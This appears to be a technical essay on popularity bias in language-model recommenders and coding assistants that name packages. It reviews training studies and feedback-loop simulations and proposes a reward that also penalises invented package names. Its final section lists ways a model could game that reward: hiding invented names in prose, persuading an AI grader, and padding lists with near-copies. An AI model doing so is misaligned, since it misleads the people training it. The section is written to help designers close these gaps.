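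The formula may not explain the balanced test either. The paper does not make clear whether each popularity group held the same number of items or the same number of user choices. If the groups had equal numbers of items, balancing the preferred answers would make p/q equal across groups, and DPO should not have changed their proportions. If they had equal numbers of user choices, the popular group would contain fewer items, each preferred more often, and the formula would predict a shift. The shift may also occur because DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected answers more than it raises that of preferred ones. Most items in a catalog are niche, so choosing rejected answers at random would mostly lower the probability of niche items.

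The formula also depends on the user, because p is the probability that this particular user chose the film. For a fan of cult films, random rejection should push the model further toward cult films. Random rejection should favor popular films for everyone only when the model knows too little about its users to predict more specific choices. Similarly, if segyio is usually the preferred answer to requests about SEG-Y files, this kind of training should make segyio more likely for the geophysicist.

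An existence penalty applied through DPO would differ from both kinds of training in the table. The rejected answers would come from the model, as in SPRec, but they would all be invented names. SPRec reduces concentration because its rejected answers include the real items the model recommends most. An existence penalty would never reject a real package such as NumPy, however often the model recommended it.

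### Why another study found less popularity bias

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that two preference training methods gave less popularity bias than fine-tuning alone. The first, S-DPO, is a version of DPO that compares each preferred item with several random rejected ones. The second, their own method NAPO, also reuses rejected items from users with similar histories, and it gave the least popularity bias.

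Both teams tested S-DPO on data from Goodreads. In the main comparison by Gao and colleagues, S-DPO slightly raised the share of the three most recommended books, from 31.7% to 32.7%. Both studies used random rejected items, so the disagreement over S-DPO probably comes from differences in the task and the measure instead.

Ding and colleagues gave the model a list of candidates and asked it to pick one, so it could pick a book it tends to recommend only when that book was on the list. The list also makes the task much easier. The model trained with S-DPO picked the right Goodreads book 67% of the time, whereas in the other study, where the model could recommend any book in the catalog, the right one was among its top five only 4% of the time. A model that is usually right recommends items about as popular as the ones people choose. If the fine-tuned model's mistakes leaned toward popular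 books, correcting them would reduce the bias without changing how the model guesses when it is unsure.

The measures also capture different things. Ding and colleagues calculated bias by taking the logarithm of one plus the number of times the recommended item appears in the training data, then subtracting the average of the same quantity over the user's history. If each of a user's past books appears 20 times and the model recommends one that appears 55 times, the bias is about 1. This is a sensible measure of popularity because it allows for users who like obscure books, but it doesn't measure concentration, which can be high even when every recommended book is obscure.

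Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can itself favor popular items. A model can therefore have less popularity bias than its fine-tuned version and still recommend items more popular than those its users tend to choose.

Different measures may also explain conflicting results for a method that changes only how the model generates its answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, found that language models often fill one user's list with near-duplicates, such as "PlayStation 3" and "PlayStation 4". They made recommendations more varied by blending in scores from a conventional recommender that ignores the text of item names. When Gao and colleagues tested the same method, the number of distinct recommendations across users fell on all four datasets. The conventional recommender in their test had very little training data and, on its own, recommended the same three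 items to everyone, so its scores could have pushed different users' recommendations toward the same items.

Bao and colleagues also traced some of the bias to a common way of ranking candidate answers, which divides the logarithm of an answer's probability by its length. Suppose one title has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, so the title's probability is 0.16. Another has two tokens at 0.3 followed by two that are almost certain once the first two are in place, so its probability is about 0.09. After dividing by length, the less likely title scores −0.60 and ranks above the other, which scores −0.92. This favors titles with predictable endings, whether or not they are popular. Developers who sample a single answer from a coding assistant don't normally rank candidates this way, so this bias is less relevant to package names.

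### Concentration when every answer is valid

Experiments by Li and colleagues give the clearest evidence that training can concentrate recommendations without penalizing invented names. They trained a small Qwen model to recommend products from Amazon's Beauty catalog (7,819 items) and its Sports and Outdoors catalog (10,052 items). The model wrote codes instead of product names. A "semantic" code is a short sequence of tokens based on the product's description, and an "atomic" code is a single token for each product. During training and testing, the decoder allowed only codes that belonged to real products, so the training program's penalty for unreadable output never applied.

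After fine-tuning, they applied reinforcement learning with several different rewards. One was random. Another rewarded the model for naming the item the user actually bought next, with an adjustment for ranking. A third used the score from a collaborative-filtering model, which predicts what a user will like from the purchases of other users. The table shows how many different products the trained models ranked first for at least one test user:

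| Reward | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 840 | 857 | 463 |
| Random | 1,313 | 840 | 878 | 459 |
| Exact match | 1,659 | 788 | 953 | 406 |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| Item's average score alone | 32 | 15 | 346 | 130 |
| Score minus item's average | 1,830 | 699 | 829 | 266 |
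| Same, adjusted for spread | 1,915 | 1,652 | 874 | 366 |

Training with a random reward barely changed the number of different products recommended, so reinforcement learning alone didn't concentrate the recommendations. Using the collaborative-filtering score as the reward cut that number by 36% to 80%. Yet when the model that supplied those scores ranked the catalog directly, its top picks varied widely across users, with 3,407 different products ranked first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports.

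To find the cause, Li and colleagues split the score for user u and item i into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

Here m(i) is the item's average score across many users, and ε(u,i) is the difference between this user's score and that average. With semantic codes, training on m(i) alone nearly eliminated variety, leaving 32 different first choices on the Beauty dataset. Subtracting m(i) from each score, which is called per-item centering, raised that number to 1,830.

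An example suggests why the average matters so much. Suppose a best-selling shampoo scores 5 for each of three shoppers, while a specialist hair oil scores 6 for the first shopper and 0 for the other two. A model that recommends the two equally often averages 3.5. Always recommending the shampoo raises the average to 5, and switching the first shopper to the oil adds only 0.33. A model can therefore get most of the gain without using the shopper's history.

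Centering subtracts 5 from every score for the shampoo and 2 from every score for the oil. The shampoo now scores 0 for everyone, and the oil scores 4, −2 and −2. Always recommending the shampoo now scores no higher on average than choosing between the two at random. The model can score higher only by recommending the oil to the shopper who wants it.

Varying the amount subtracted supports this account. On Beauty with semantic codes, doubling the item averages produced 358 distinct first choices, subtracting half of each average produced 1,349, and subtracting all of it produced 1,830. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest averages produced 27% to 44% of the improvement from full centering across the four settings. The collaborative-filtering reward also reduced the number of distinct first choices with three other scoring models and two other language models, so the effect isn't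 limited to one pair of models.

On Sports, the exact-match reward slightly reduced the number of distinct first choices with both kinds of code, although with semantic codes the share of the catalog in users' top tens rose from 26.9% to 30.4%. Centering recovered only part of the loss. Dividing each centered score by how much the item's score usually varies between users helped much more with semantic codes, raising the number of distinct first choices to 1,652, about twice the starting value. The exact-match runs with semantic codes used a learning rate more than three times that of the other rewards. With atomic codes the learning rates were equal, and exact matching still increased variety on Beauty and reduced it on Sports.

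A tenfold increase in the penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference. With semantic codes, the collaborative-filtering count rose from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports. Even the larger penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model in a short training run. A developer who relies on this penalty to protect niche names should therefore check that it is strong enough.

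The narrowing favored popular products. Items that lost all their first places were less popular than those that kept some, but they were not all niche products. On Beauty with semantic codes, the typical item that lost its place was still more popular than 81% of the catalog, compared with 90% for the typical item that stayed. An item's average score is also a rough measure of its popularity. Purchase counts accounted for 38% of the variation in average scores on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

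Overall accuracy could stay nearly level while accuracy on moderately popular products fell. On Beauty with semantic codes, the collaborative-filtering reward moved the hit rate, the share of users whose next purchase appeared in the model's top ten, from 8.5% to 8.4%. Among users who next bought something from the middle 60% of the popularity ranking, the hit rate fell from 3.5% to 3.2% on Beauty and from 1.2% to 0.5% on Sports. The spread-adjusted reward raised these figures to 4.0% and 1.5%, both above the starting values. On Beauty, this gain came partly at the expense of users who wanted popular products, whose hit rate was 14.2%, compared with 15.6% under the uncorrected reward.

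### A recommender that writes titles freely

In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to naming packages. Their models read movie discussions from Reddit and wrote lists of 20 films as ordinary text, so they could name films that were outside the catalog or didn't exist. The reward was 1 for a film the user had responded to positively and 0 for any other, including repeated, unsuitable and out-of-catalog films.

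An invented film therefore scored no worse than a real but unsuitable one. This is the "relevance alone" reward from the earlier test design, which has no separate penalty for invented films. It also gives a real film that is missing from the catalog the same score as an invented one.

Fine-tuning had already raised the share of recommended films that were in the catalog above 99%. That share gradually declined during reinforcement learning, even though out-of-catalog films received no reward. The decline was slower with Rank-GRPO, which scores each place in the list separately, than with ordinary GRPO, which gives the whole list one score. A single score can reward an out-of-catalog title for good recommendations elsewhere in the list.

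Zhu and colleagues measured how many of the films users liked appeared in the recommended lists and how high they ranked. In the largest model trained on the Reddit data, the share of liked films found in the top 20 rose from 15.4% after fine-tuning to 23.7% after Rank-GRPO. The study did not report whether the recommendations shifted toward more popular films or covered less of the catalog. The model could have improved by matching films to requests more closely, by naming more of the films that many people like, or both.

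The fine-tuning data could also have changed the popularity of the recommendations before reinforcement learning began. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest films, mapped them to the catalog and adjusted their scores to fit how often users liked each film. In one example, a user asks for films about sailing in the old days, preferably without submarines or the Second World War. The adjustment raised *Das Boot*, which is about a German submarine in that war, from seventh place to fourth and lowered *The Sea Hawk*, a 1940 film about privateers, from third to fifth. *Das Boot* had a popularity count of 523, compared with 17 for *The Sea Hawk*.

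This is one example, and a popularity adjustment may improve recommendations on average. But all the films involved are real, so a penalty for naming nonexistent films would not discourage the model from learning the new order.

### What carries over to naming packages

An existence score resembles the item average in the experiments by Li and colleagues because it does not depend on the user's needs. Package X, for example, scores −1 on every request. Training with an existence penalty alone is therefore closest to training on item averages alone, which left 32 different items as first choices on the Beauty dataset.

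The comparison is limited because item averages differed among valid products, whereas an existence penalty gives NumPy and segyio the same score. Popular names gain an advantage only when niche attempts fail more often, as in Case B. The Amazon results show that reinforcement learning can turn an advantage that is the same for every request into severe concentration, but they don't show how much concentration the smaller and less direct advantage in Case B would cause.

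Per-item centering would not fix an existence penalty either. Package X's average score is −1, so subtracting that average leaves 0 and removes the penalty. Centering could help with another part of the reward, such as scores from a judge that rates NumPy highly whatever the request.

A coding assistant restricted to registered package names could still concentrate on a few packages, since the Amazon models recommended only real products and still narrowed their choices. But restricting the Amazon models to real products also removed the problem that drives Case B. A model that can't write an invalid code never has to distinguish an obscure product from an invented one, and never loses reward for confusing them. The Amazon models also had to recommend something every time, so these experiments can't show how often a penalized model would abstain instead of turning to a popular name.

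Most of these datasets also define the right answer differently, as whatever the user chose next. People often choose from what a website already shows them, which is part of why popular items are right more often. Segyio, however, reads the headers of the geophysicist's file regardless of how few people have installed it. A reward that checks whether the code works could therefore favor a niche package where purchase records would favor a popular product.

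## Deciding how much popularity is too much

Before correcting a model's preference for popular items, a developer has to choose a standard for good recommendations, such as purchase records or working code. Equal exposure is a poor standard, because the model would recommend abandoned packages as often as NumPy. If NumPy is the best answer to 70% of requests, a correction that reduces its share to 50% gives a worse answer to at least 20% of requests.

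### The case for popular defaults

A program may depend on a library for years, so the library's upkeep matters as well as its features. When a new version of Python breaks a popular library, many users notice and someone usually repairs it. If a niche library's only maintainer loses interest, its users have to repair it themselves or rewrite their programs. More people also read a popular library's code, so someone is more likely to find and report a security flaw, while an obscure package may have had no outside review.

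Documentation and hiring are also reasons to choose popular tools. Gu and colleagues list more than 200,000 Stack Overflow entries for React, a tool for building web interfaces, and just over 5,000 for its newer rival SolidJS. They rate demand in job advertisements as high for skills in the React combination they tested and low for the SolidJS one. A company that builds on SolidJS may therefore struggle to replace the programmer who chose it.

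Models also work better with familiar languages and frameworks, as the earlier results showed, so a specialist tool has to be much better to make up for the difference. The gap remained when Gu and colleagues set tasks for which a less common technology might be the better choice, such as a chat system with many simultaneous users. The assistants typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools, and often five to ten with niche ones. On the programming puzzles, about 60% of DeepSeek-V3's Racket programs failed to compile, compared with 14% of its Java programs.

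Finally, popularity is evidence of quality. If thousands of programmers have tried a library and kept it, it probably does its job. When a user asks only for "something to handle tables", the model has little other information to base its choice on.

### The case against them

Those thousands of programmers may have had different needs from the geophysicist's. NumPy's popularity shows that it handles arrays well, but not whether it handles SEG-Y headers.

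A popular library's better maintenance and review can be weighed against a niche library's better fit. Suppose that decoding the headers by hand with NumPy takes 20 hours, while using segyio takes one. If there is a 10% chance that segyio's maintainers abandon it, and replacing it would then take 40 hours, the expected time with segyio is 1 + 0.10 × 40 = 5 hours, so it is the better choice. NumPy would be better only if the chance of having to replace segyio were above 47.5%. For multiplying matrices, a niche library saves no time, so even a small risk of abandonment favors NumPy.

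Popular defaults also make it harder for new projects and little-known authors to find users. This matters more when an assistant acts on its own advice. Ong and Vikati (2026) point out in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, installs the tool it picks, so a developer may never see the alternatives. Authors can lose out even when an assistant uses their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that programmers who rely on AI have less direct contact with the people who maintain open-source software, and that many maintainers depend on this contact for their rewards.

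Another danger is a shared point of failure. Suppose every library has a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year, and 1,000 projects all use the same one. All 1,000 are then affected about one year in a hundred, which averages to ten projects a year. If the projects are split evenly among ten libraries, the average is still ten, but a single flaw affects only 100. Concentration makes large failures more likely without raising the average damage. Better review may make flaws rarer in a popular library, but attackers also have more to gain from finding them.

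Recommendations can also become training data for later models. An assistant suggests a library, programmers publish code that uses it, and the next model learns from that code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024, so a large amount of code could enter training data this way.

How strongly this favors popular libraries is unknown. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* describes the whole cycle, but its researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured it from end to end. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) gives one reason for doubt. Of the 26,760 code changes by AI agents that it examined, only 1.3% added a new dependency, and the agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. In existing projects, agents may mostly repeat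 choices people have already made. The agents' own preferences probably matter more in new projects.

### Feedback loops in simulations

Three studies use simulations to examine what happens when a recommender system learns from behavior that its own recommendations influenced. None involves software packages. The studies show how a feedback loop can work, but not how strong it is among programmers.

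Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, begin with a mathematical model of two products, A and B. Without recommendations, each buyer chooses A with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and buyers accept its recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next buyer chooses A is then

$$P(A) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if A has sold more} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if B has sold more} \end{cases}$$

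With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the chance that a buyer chooses A is 85% when A leads and 35% when B leads. In the long run, A's market share settles at 85% in about 73% of cases and at 35% in the rest. The loop usually strengthens the favorite, but early luck can leave the less preferred product permanently ahead. The leader never takes the whole market, because half of the buyers ignore the recommendation.

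Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 buyers and 50 products. Buyers preferred products close to their tastes but knew only some of them. A recommendation made a buyer aware of a product and also more likely to choose it. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated markets:

| Recommendations | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.67 |
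| What similar buyers bought | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Same, with overall best sellers marked down | 0.74 | 1.83 |
| List of the five best sellers | 0.85 | not reported |

When the system gave less weight to best sellers, each person bought a wider range of products, yet total sales became slightly more concentrated. This can happen when people discover the same new things. Suppose four programmers each use a different library, and an assistant introduces all of them to a fifth. Each programmer now uses two libraries, but the fifth library accounts for half of all use. The Gini coefficient across the five libraries rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Users may therefore truthfully report that an assistant has broadened their choices while the community relies more on one library.

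Whether a recommender increases concentration also depends on what it replaces. Both systems based on similar buyers produced more concentration than no recommendations, but less than a best-seller list. A coding assistant could broaden choices among programmers who used to pick from lists of top libraries and narrow them among those who used to ask a specialist.

The strength of the recommendation also matters. When a recommendation only made buyers aware of a product, marking down best sellers reduced the Gini coefficient by 1.4% instead of raising it. An agent that installs its own choice is much closer to the opposite extreme. More concentration isn't always a loss, though. Fleder and Hosanagar note that people gain from watching the same films because they can discuss them. Programmers who use the same library can similarly share code and advice.

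Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated repeated training in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They compared 100 simulated users' choices under several recommenders with their choices under an ideal one that knew what each user would enjoy. For each pair of similar users, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. The ideal recommender is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

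After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When the system retrained at every step on behavior it had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without making users better off. Users whom the recommendations served worst tended to show the most excess similarity, so an average score could hide this harm.

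Two of the recommenders made users about equally similar to one another, but one of them spread consumption much less evenly across items. A developer who wants to limit both homogenization and concentration therefore has to set a target for each.

*EchoTrace* applies this kind of loop to recommenders that use language models. The researchers took real records of users' choices of films, books and businesses, divided the later part of each record into five periods, and replaced the users' choices with the system's recommendations. Each system then retrained on the result. Two of the three systems used a language model to write user profiles or extra training examples. On all three datasets, both recommended more popular items than users had actually chosen. The third system, which used a language model to make recommendations directly, showed no such increase at first, but 4% to 13% of its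 recommendations were invalid or nonexistent items.

Popularity bias generally grew over the five periods. Errors persisted but did not clearly grow. For example, the language model got more than 93% of users' occupations wrong throughout. The share of users' real film choices that the direct recommender recovered fell by up to 6%. When half of the new data came from users' real choices, the bias and errors were generally weaker, and that share rose by 24%. This suggests that code written without an assistant's advice could help limit a similar loop among packages. Replacing all human choices was a deliberate stress test, and the direct recommender used OPT-6.7B, a small and old model, so the numbers are a poor guide to current assistants.

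Feedback also makes popularity weaker evidence of quality. A thousand programmers who chose a library independently provide far more evidence than a thousand who accepted the same assistant's suggestion.

### Matching a reference mix

Recommender researchers call one alternative to equal exposure *calibration*, which here means matching the proportions in a list to a reference, such as a user's viewing history, rather than matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A calibrated list for this person contains about 70% romance and 30% action. A list designed for maximum diversity might contain half of each, which would overstate the viewer's interest in action. For packages, the reference could be the mix of popular and niche libraries that would serve users best.

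Systems optimized only for accuracy tend to miss such targets. If a system has no information about the viewer except the 70/30 split, always predicting romance is right 70% of the time. Randomly predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Adding information about each film's popularity may not help. In Steck's second example, the viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, and the top action film's share of action viewing is 2.1 times the tenth romance film's share of romance viewing. The tenth romance film is still slightly more likely to be the viewer's next choice than the top action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action films.

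To measure the mismatch, Steck uses the KL divergence between the reference mix p and the recommended mix q:

$$C(p,q) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log\frac{p(g)}{\tilde{q}(g)}, \qquad \tilde{q}(g) = 0.99\,q(g) + 0.01\,p(g)$$

The sum runs over categories g, such as genres or popularity bands. The small adjustment to q prevents division by zero. The measure is sensitive to losses in small categories: reducing a category from 2% to 1% counts nearly 20 times as much as reducing one from 50% to 49%, so it is well suited to niche packages.

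But a matching mix doesn't guarantee good answers. A film fan can enjoy an action film tonight or next week, while the geophysicist needs segyio for one particular request. Suppose NumPy is best for 70% of requests and specialist libraries for 30%. A model that picks between them at random in those proportions has the same perfectly calibrated mix as a model that answers every request correctly, but it gives the right kind of answer only 58% of the time.

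A mismatch is more informative. If specialist libraries are best for 30% of requests but the model recommends them for only 10%, at least 20% of requests got a popular library when a specialist one would have been better. Calibration can therefore reveal errors, but we still need niche recall, the share of niche requests that get a suitable package, to check whether the right users got the right packages.

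Past behavior can also be a bad reference. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, notes that old preferences may no longer apply and that a user with only one past interest will get an even narrower list. Steck's solution is to blend the user's history with a broader mix. Adding documentaries as a third genre and giving an even mix of the three a 10% weight changes the target from 70/30/0 to about 66/30/3. A similar allowance could give newly published packages some exposure before they have any users.

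The choice of reference can even determine whether a correction should increase or reduce the share of popular choices. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure for films that can compare recommendations with either everyone's viewing or one user's. Suppose popular films make up 80% of all viewing but only 30% of one user's. If half of the films recommended to this user are popular, that is too few compared with everyone's viewing but too many compared with the user's own.

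### Three references for one request

Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code to choose a way to manage state, meaning the data that a web page tracks while someone uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Three models current in early 2026 gave 88 usable answers. Their first choice was Zustand 57 times (65%), TanStack Query 17 times (19%) and React Context, which is built into React, 14 times (16%). Redux, a long-established library, was never the first choice.

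Compared with **actual usage**, these answers look skewed toward add-on libraries, especially Zustand. Certificates.dev's *Breaking Down State of React 2025 Results* reports that 34% of developers in the annual State of React survey used no state-management library, about twice the share of answers that recommended React Context. To match usage, some answers would also have to recommend Redux. But usage includes old projects whose developers might choose differently today, and it can change quickly. According to the survey itself, the share of developers using Zustand rose from 28% to 41% in the year to 2024.

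**Expert choices** could make the same answers look reasonable. The survey respondents' opinions are a rough substitute for those of an expert panel. In 2024, respondents rated Zustand more positively than any other state-management tool except one built into React, and in 2025 many had a negative view of Redux. By this standard, never putting Redux first seems defensible. A better test would be to have several experienced React developers choose a tool for the same project, although they may still favor tools they already know.

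Whether 57 recommendations of Zustand in 88 answers is too many depends on what the users said they needed. If all the requests came from developers who only wanted several parts of a page to share a color theme, React Context would be enough, and 74 of the answers would have added an unnecessary library. If the developers mainly needed to keep data from a server up to date, TanStack Query would fit best, and only 17 answers would be right. If they had a lot of shared data that changed within the page, all 57 recommendations of Zustand could be good.

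| Reference | Zustand, 65% of answers | Redux, 0% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual usage | Probably too many | Too few |
| Developers' opinions | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Need: share a color theme | Far too many | Correct |
| Need: manage complex data within the page | Reasonable | Possibly too few |

Ong and Vikati say they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. Stating more precisely what the tool is needed for would help, because someone could then test whether each tool does it.

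For the geophysicist, overall usage is the wrong reference. A model that recommended NumPy and segyio in proportion to their downloads would almost never recommend segyio, even to people with SEG-Y files. Usage among people who read such files would be much more informative, but download counts don't record why someone installed a package. They also include installations that an assistant recommended, so a developer who updates the reference every year could gradually build the model's own bias into it.

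When the user states a need, that need is the best reference for judging whether a model favors popular packages too much, and expert choices can settle which packages meet it. If several packages meet the need equally well, maintenance and security are good reasons to prefer the popular one. Usage data is most helpful when the request is vague, and it should preferably come from similar recent projects.

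To turn these judgments into a target mix, the developer also has to weight each kind of request by how often users make it. A test set may deliberately be split evenly between requests that need a niche package and requests that need a popular one. If only 10% of real requests need a niche package, a model trained to match that split would recommend niche packages five times as often as users need them.

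## Correcting a shift toward popular items

The right correction depends on what caused the shift. If a model chooses NumPy because the niche names it produces often don't exist, the developer should first make those names more reliable. If the names are reliable but the reward is the same for NumPy and a niche library like segyio, the developer should change the reward. Changing the reward before the names are reliable would also encourage failed attempts at niche names.

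### Making niche names more reliable

In Case B of the worked example, only 70% of niche attempts gave a real name. Suppose the developer raises that 70% to 97% before training, using one of the methods below. The average reward for a niche attempt rises from −0.30 to −0.03, and with β = 0.5 the weights become

- popular attempts: 0.60 × exp(−0.01/0.5) = 0.588
- niche attempts: 0.40 × exp(−0.03/0.5) = 0.377

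Rescaling raises the share of niche names among real names from 20.9% to 38.6%. With the harsher training at β = 0.1, it raises the share from 2.5% to 34.8%.

In this example, invented names make up about 1.8% of answers both before and after the penalty, so almost all of the reduction comes from the better names. A developer who achieves this may not need an existence penalty.

The simplest method is to look up each package name in the registry after the model answers. If a name isn't registered, the program should give the model a list of registered packages whose descriptions match the request and let it choose again. If the program only deleted unregistered names, the geophysicist would get no package when the model tried to name segyio and got it wrong.

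### Restricting the model to registered names

*PackMonitor* prevents the model from finishing an unregistered name. It works in four steps:

1. Before any request arrives, the program converts a list of 706,618 PyPI names into an automaton, a map of which characters can come next at each point in a registered name.
2. As the model writes, a parser watches for the command "pip install" inside a block of code. Everywhere else, the model writes freely.
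3. After that command, the program checks each possible next token against the automaton, character by character, because one token can contain several characters.
4. The program gives zero probability to any token that can't lead to a registered name. It allows a space or line break only after a complete name.

In tests on five small models, invented names in these commands fell to zero, scores on HumanEval didn't change, and answers took 7% to 28% longer. The number of real names changed by less than 4% in four of the models and rose by about 60% in CodeLlama. Retrieval followed by self-refinement cut CodeLlama's invention rate from 6.3% to 1.3%, but it also cut the number of real names from 941 to 228.

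The guarantee covers only "pip install" commands, so an import statement or a list of requirements can still contain an invented name. The model also cannot abstain once it has written the command, and must complete a registered name even if none suits the request.

That name can be a poor choice even when the model gives a better one a higher probability. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, give the example of a shopper who wants soccer shoes from a catalog that has only "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes". Without restrictions, the model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" only 0.06. But it starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and would usually continue with "shoes". The restriction allows only "gloves" after "soccer", so the shopper gets gloves 60% of the time and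 used shoes 36% of the time.

The catalog in this example is a prefix tree, in which names that start the same way share a branch. The model picks a branch before it reaches the point where the catalog excludes the name it is writing. A coding assistant that starts to write the name of an invented seismology package could likewise end up with an unrelated package whose name begins with the same letters. That package would count as a real niche name, so the niche share could rise while niche recall stayed the same.

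Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by sometimes rejecting an answer and trying again. At each step, their program records how much of the model's probability fell on permitted tokens, then multiplies these amounts to get the chance of accepting the answer. For gloves, that chance is 0.1, and 0.6 × 0.1 gives the model's original probability of 0.06. For used shoes, it is 0.9, and 0.36 × 0.9 gives the original 0.324. If 12.6% of a model's names are invented, as in the worked example, the method takes an average of about 1/(1 − 0.126) = 1.14 attempts per name.

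The correction restores the model's own preferences among valid names, including any preference for popular ones. In the worked example, it would leave the niche share at 32.0%.

Restricted decoding doesn't guarantee variety either. Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, applied a prefix tree to a film recommender without retraining it. Films outside the catalog fell from 2.08% of recommendations to zero, but repeated films rose from 3.12% to 4.86%. The share of users whose next film appeared in the list barely changed, from 7.47% to 7.43%.

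The way titles were written also affected variety. When Goksu and colleagues trained a model on titles such as "The Matrix", its recommendations covered 41.4% of the catalog, compared with 47.9% for titles such as "Matrix, The". In the first format, 18.4% of all titles start with the same token. The format also changed the training text, though, so the shared token in the prefix tree may not explain the whole difference. Package names that begin with "py" or "python" could cause a similar problem.

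### Retrieving candidates

Retrieval can supply a niche name that a model would never have recalled. In *Retrieval Augmented Conversational Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a recommender that searches 337,731 films. A small retrieval model picks 25 candidates based on films mentioned in the conversation, and a language model uses them to write the recommendations. The researchers trained only the retrieval model, rewarding it when the language model ranked the right film highly.

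More than 99% of the recommended titles matched a film in the collection. On unpopular films, which the researchers defined as those absent from the training data, the system scored nearly four times as high as the language model alone. However, popularity bias remained. On Reddit conversations, the ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.0013 for unpopular films and 0.0444 overall.

For packages, the developer should index the description of every working package in the registry, not just the most downloaded ones, and search them using the user's own words, such as "SEG-Y". The developer can then allow the model to name only retrieved packages or none, which prevents it from inventing names.

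A model restricted to real items may still pick the most famous candidate. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) eliminated out-of-catalog items with three methods: retrieval, restricting titles and restricting item codes. They measured accuracy and repetition but not popularity, so their results can't show which method best protects niche items.

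### A reward for suitable alternatives

If niche names are reliable and the shift persists, the next thing to examine is the reward. It should be higher for a suitable package than for one that merely exists, and it should give credit for naming several good alternatives.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, developed a reward called FORK that does something similar for long answers. Each training question comes with a list of points that a good answer should cover. *Recall* is the share of those points that the answer covers, weighted by importance. *Precision* is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK gives each point one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit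 passes a threshold that an AI grader chooses.

FORK combines precision P and recall R as

$$F_\gamma = \frac{(1+\gamma^2)\,P\,R}{\gamma^2 P + R}$$

where a larger γ gives recall more weight. This weighted harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. If an answer has perfect precision but covers one point in ten, a simple average scores it 0.55, while F with γ = 1 scores it 0.18.

Rewarding recall alone raised recall on medical questions from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long, and an AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. With FORK at γ = 1, recall was 32.5% and the judge preferred the new answers 68.0% of the time. Raising γ to 1.25 increased recall to 35.8%, but raising it to 2 lowered precision without any further gain in recall.

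A developer could adapt this to packages. P and R would be precision and recall over packages, as in the Package Utility score, but measured against the packages that suit the request. H is the number of invented names. When there are more suitable packages than the user asked for, R should count only the number requested. The reward could be

$$r = \begin{cases} F_\gamma(P,R) - \lambda H & \text{if the answer names at least one package} \\ a & \text{if it names none} \end{cases}$$

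F rewards relevance and suitable alternatives, λ sets the existence penalty, and a is the payment for abstaining. The table shows the rewards for the geophysicist's request if segyio and a second library, package Y, are both suitable, with γ = 1, λ = 1 and a = 0.1:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| segyio and package Y | 1.00 |
| segyio, package Y and NumPy | 0.80 |
| segyio | 0.67 |
| No package | 0.10 |
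| NumPy | 0.00 |
| segyio and the invented package X | −0.50 |
| Package X | −1.00 |

Under the existence penalty alone, NumPy always scored higher than an attempt at segyio. Here, an attempt that produces segyio 70% of the time and an invented name otherwise earns 0.70 × 0.67 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.17 on average, more than either NumPy or abstaining. With λ = 3 instead of 1, the same attempt earns −0.43, and abstaining is better. Raising reliability to 97% increases the average to 0.56 even with λ = 3, which is another reason to fix reliability first.

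### How a model could exploit the reward

A model can satisfy the existence term by naming any registered package, or by putting invented names in parts of the answer the checker doesn't cover, such as ordinary prose. The developer should therefore check the whole answer and penalize the number of invented names rather than their share of the list.

The **relevance** term is only as reliable as the judgment used to score it. When Ryu and colleagues compared their AI grader with the majority view of three stronger models, the correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. A model could learn to write persuasive descriptions of unsuitable packages, so tests on real files are safer than a grader's opinion where possible.

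The recall term can encourage long lists, as it did on the medical questions. A model could also get credit for several near-copies of one library. A possible remedy, based on how FORK divides credit, is to treat near-copies as a single alternative and give full credit for only one.

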